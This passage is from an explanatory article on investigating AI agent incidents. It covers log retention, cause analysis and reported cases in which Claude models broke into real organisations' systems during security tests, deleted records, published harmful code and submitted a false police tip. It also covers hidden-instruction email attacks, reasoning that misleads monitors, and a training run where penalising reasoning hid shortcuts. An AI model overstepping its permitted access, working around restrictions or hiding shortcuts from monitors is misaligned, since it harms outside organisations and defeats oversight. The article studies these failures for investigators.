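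| Tool calls and results | Two cancellation requests and the website's responses | What the agent did and what information it had |
| Permissions | Access to the hotel account, with no limit on cancellations | Whether anything could have stopped it |
| Written reasoning | A remark that both bookings are for the same night | A possible reason for the mistake |
| Outside effects | The hotel's own list of cancelled bookings | Whether any harm occurred |

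Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffolding replaces the older part with a summary. Investigators need both the original text and the summary, because from then on the model works only from the summary of that part.

### Causes, and the data needed to find them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and industry use to study human error. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

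- **System factors** are in place before anyone uses the agent: its training data and feedback, the training method, the standing instructions and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information.
- **Cognitive errors** are the visible mistakes: overlooking an input, misinterpreting it, choosing badly, or carrying out an action wrongly. The label describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a mind like a person's.

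All three could be present in the hotel example. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks more than asking questions, the website may have listed both bookings under one reference number, and the agent may have taken "duplicate" to mean both. Each cause might need a different remedy, such as new training, a clearer website, or scaffolding that asks the traveller to confirm.

To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs from the model and from each part of the scaffolding. They also need documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools, including their state before and after the agent used them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Without the logs, outsiders could not tell whether the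 model had mistaken those instructions for the user's, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

Developers may not keep logs long enough for an incident to be investigated. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage except where the law required it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

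The framework produces candidate causes but does not show how to choose between them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. Anthropic's investigation of its own models is one of the most detailed public attempts so far.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth case.

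In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used access it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and deleted records.
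- An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon an impossible task and the command to stop had failed.

Anthropic's July search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought the model could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search quickly, and missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Its staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found in it the fourth incident, which dated from January.

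Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person almost 400 working years at five minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That result is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search method. If the method misses a share m of such incidents, the probability that it finds all four is

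(1 − m)⁴,

which falls to 5% only when m reaches about 0.53. Finding all four is therefore consistent with missing half of all similar cases. The staff also knew about these four when they designed the search. They could measure m better by hiding artificial incidents among the transcripts. If the search found 60 out of 60, the rule of three would limit m to about 5% for incidents of that kind.

### Editing the transcript to test a cause

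In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September it withdrew that conclusion and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

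Anthropic's researchers read the models' reasoning, paused transcripts to ask the models questions, and used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. They also used resampling, in which they edited a transcript, reran the model from that point many times, and counted how often it still took the harmful action. Resampling is the closest of these methods to a controlled experiment. For Opus 4.7, it distinguished between two explanations that both fit the original transcript.

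| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. Opus 4.7 apparently already took the target to be real, but it had treated a reachable system with the right name as part of the exercise.

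Mythos 5 responded differently. Stronger evidence that the internet was real, given just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which its reasoning mentioned that possibility from 11% to 88%. The model still went beyond the test environment in about 45% of these reruns. Only an unambiguous statement that the internet was real stopped the original plan completely, but the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

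Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the transcript ended with a reminder of which systems were in scope, but in 40% when three of the model's own steps followed the reminder. The model's earlier actions seem to have made it more likely to continue, which would help explain how a run of many hours went so far wrong.

These experiments are fairly good evidence of what triggered each action, but much weaker evidence of why training produced a model that would respond this way. Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder biased reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

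### Is written reasoning reliable evidence?

In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly identified only about 1% of the evidence in its reasoning as coming from the real internet. The researchers then showed the same tool results, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them likely to be real. Either the earlier conversation had distorted the model's interpretation, or its written reasoning was incomplete. There is some evidence that the reasoning was incomplete, because the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

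The reasoning can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But in the incident with the internal research model, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

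Training can also make reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means satisfying the checks on a task without doing it as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought it had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

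Investigators can therefore treat an agent's reasoning like a witness's account, as a source of leads to check against other records. If the reasoning mentions a document, they can check whether the agent had opened it. If it includes a motive, they can edit the transcript to remove that motive, rerun the agent, and see whether the action changes. A lack of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

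### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

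It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Several things would have made the case hard to detect. The agent's task was to use web pages, so a submitted form would have looked like a success and might not have produced an error. Anthropic's summer searches focused on break-ins during security tests. The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective complained. These factors don't explain any delay between finding the tip and telling the police.

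Anthropic made the case public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The review groups the incidents into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data, and evading limits in the model's own web-reading tool. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. This is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

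### Recording effects outside the transcript

The Philadelphia transcript could show that the agent had submitted the form, but only the police site's records could show what had happened to the tip. The transcript might have been the same if the tip had reached a detective. In the hotel example, a website could display "cancelled" and then fail to process the cancellation, or cancel a booking and return an error.

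An agent's account of its own work also needs an independent check because agents in case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog have altered records, hidden a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins, but investigators can be confident of that only if the agent could not have edited the logs.

A developer could keep three linked records: the action the model requested, the action the scaffolding carried out, and the resulting change in outside systems. Software that the agent can't control would write the last two. For a web agent, this could be a gateway that logs every outgoing connection. With such a log, Anthropic's staff might have been able to look up which tests had reached the internet instead of inferring it from 481 million transcripts.

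### Why a rerun may end differently

Replaying the runway model on its recorded images should give the same answer every time, but an agent's run may not repeat. A language model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called temperature. It then usually picks at random according to those probabilities. If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 99% chance at 0.2. Recording the random seed helps but may not be enough. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order when they are handling other requests, and a tiny rounding difference can tip a close choice.

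Small differences matter in a long run. Mythos 5 took about 1,881 actions. If each had a 99.9% chance of matching the original, the whole run would match with probability

0.999¹⁸⁸¹ ≈ 15%.

The outside world is even harder to reproduce. Websites change, and investigators should not repeat an attack on a real company. They can feed the recorded tool results back to the model, but as with Uber's sensor data, the recordings stop matching once the model acts differently from the original run. Anthropic used another Claude model to simulate the missing results, and acknowledges that the simulated results may have led to unrepresentative behaviour.

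Rerunning an incident many times can still show how likely its outcome was. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, or once in 18 attempts. An investigator with only the original transcript could have read the stop as good judgement, and would probably have been too optimistic about how the model would behave next time.

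### No operational design domain for a general-purpose model

The runway model's developers can test it against a list of operating conditions, its operational design domain (ODD). No comparable list exists for a model that accepts any text and can use almost any tool, so its developers cannot say whether their tests are complete or representative.

The September assessment describes such a gap. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Each feature may seem ordinary by itself, like low sun or a wet runway. Anthropic has since added such a test, but says that building evaluations that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

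The new tests can measure how often a model fails under chosen conditions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. To estimate the failure rate in service, developers would also need to know how often those conditions arise. At a 33% failure rate, conditions that arise in one task in a million would lead to about one severe failure in three million tasks, or one in three thousand if they arise in one task in a thousand. The automated tester was also trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so the measured rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

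A company that deploys an agent for a single job can define something closer to an ODD. The hotel agent might have access to one account, handle only requests about existing bookings, and need approval for a second cancellation. Ordinary software can enforce the access and approval limits, and the company can test the agent on a representative set of past requests. The results would be evidence about the hotel agent, but not about the same model with different tools.

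### What outsiders can see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests, so it did not have to ask for transcripts. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. The model did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time, so the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests cannot explain these cases.

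METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the four break-ins and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. Anthropic found the January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, before the investigation began. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test its interpretation, although they cannot run the internal checks that require the model's weights.

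The public mostly sees summaries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a public incident database. It attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments, which is close to the explanation Anthropic gave in July. A researcher who counted causes across such entries would miss the biased reasoning that Anthropic described in September.

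Incident-reporting laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, give regulators more information than they give the public. Ezell and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, developers would report the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and a root-cause analysis. The draft did not specify which logs the analysis should use.

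California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. Critical safety incidents are mainly those involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The four break-ins injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight, so the law probably did not require the company to report any of them.
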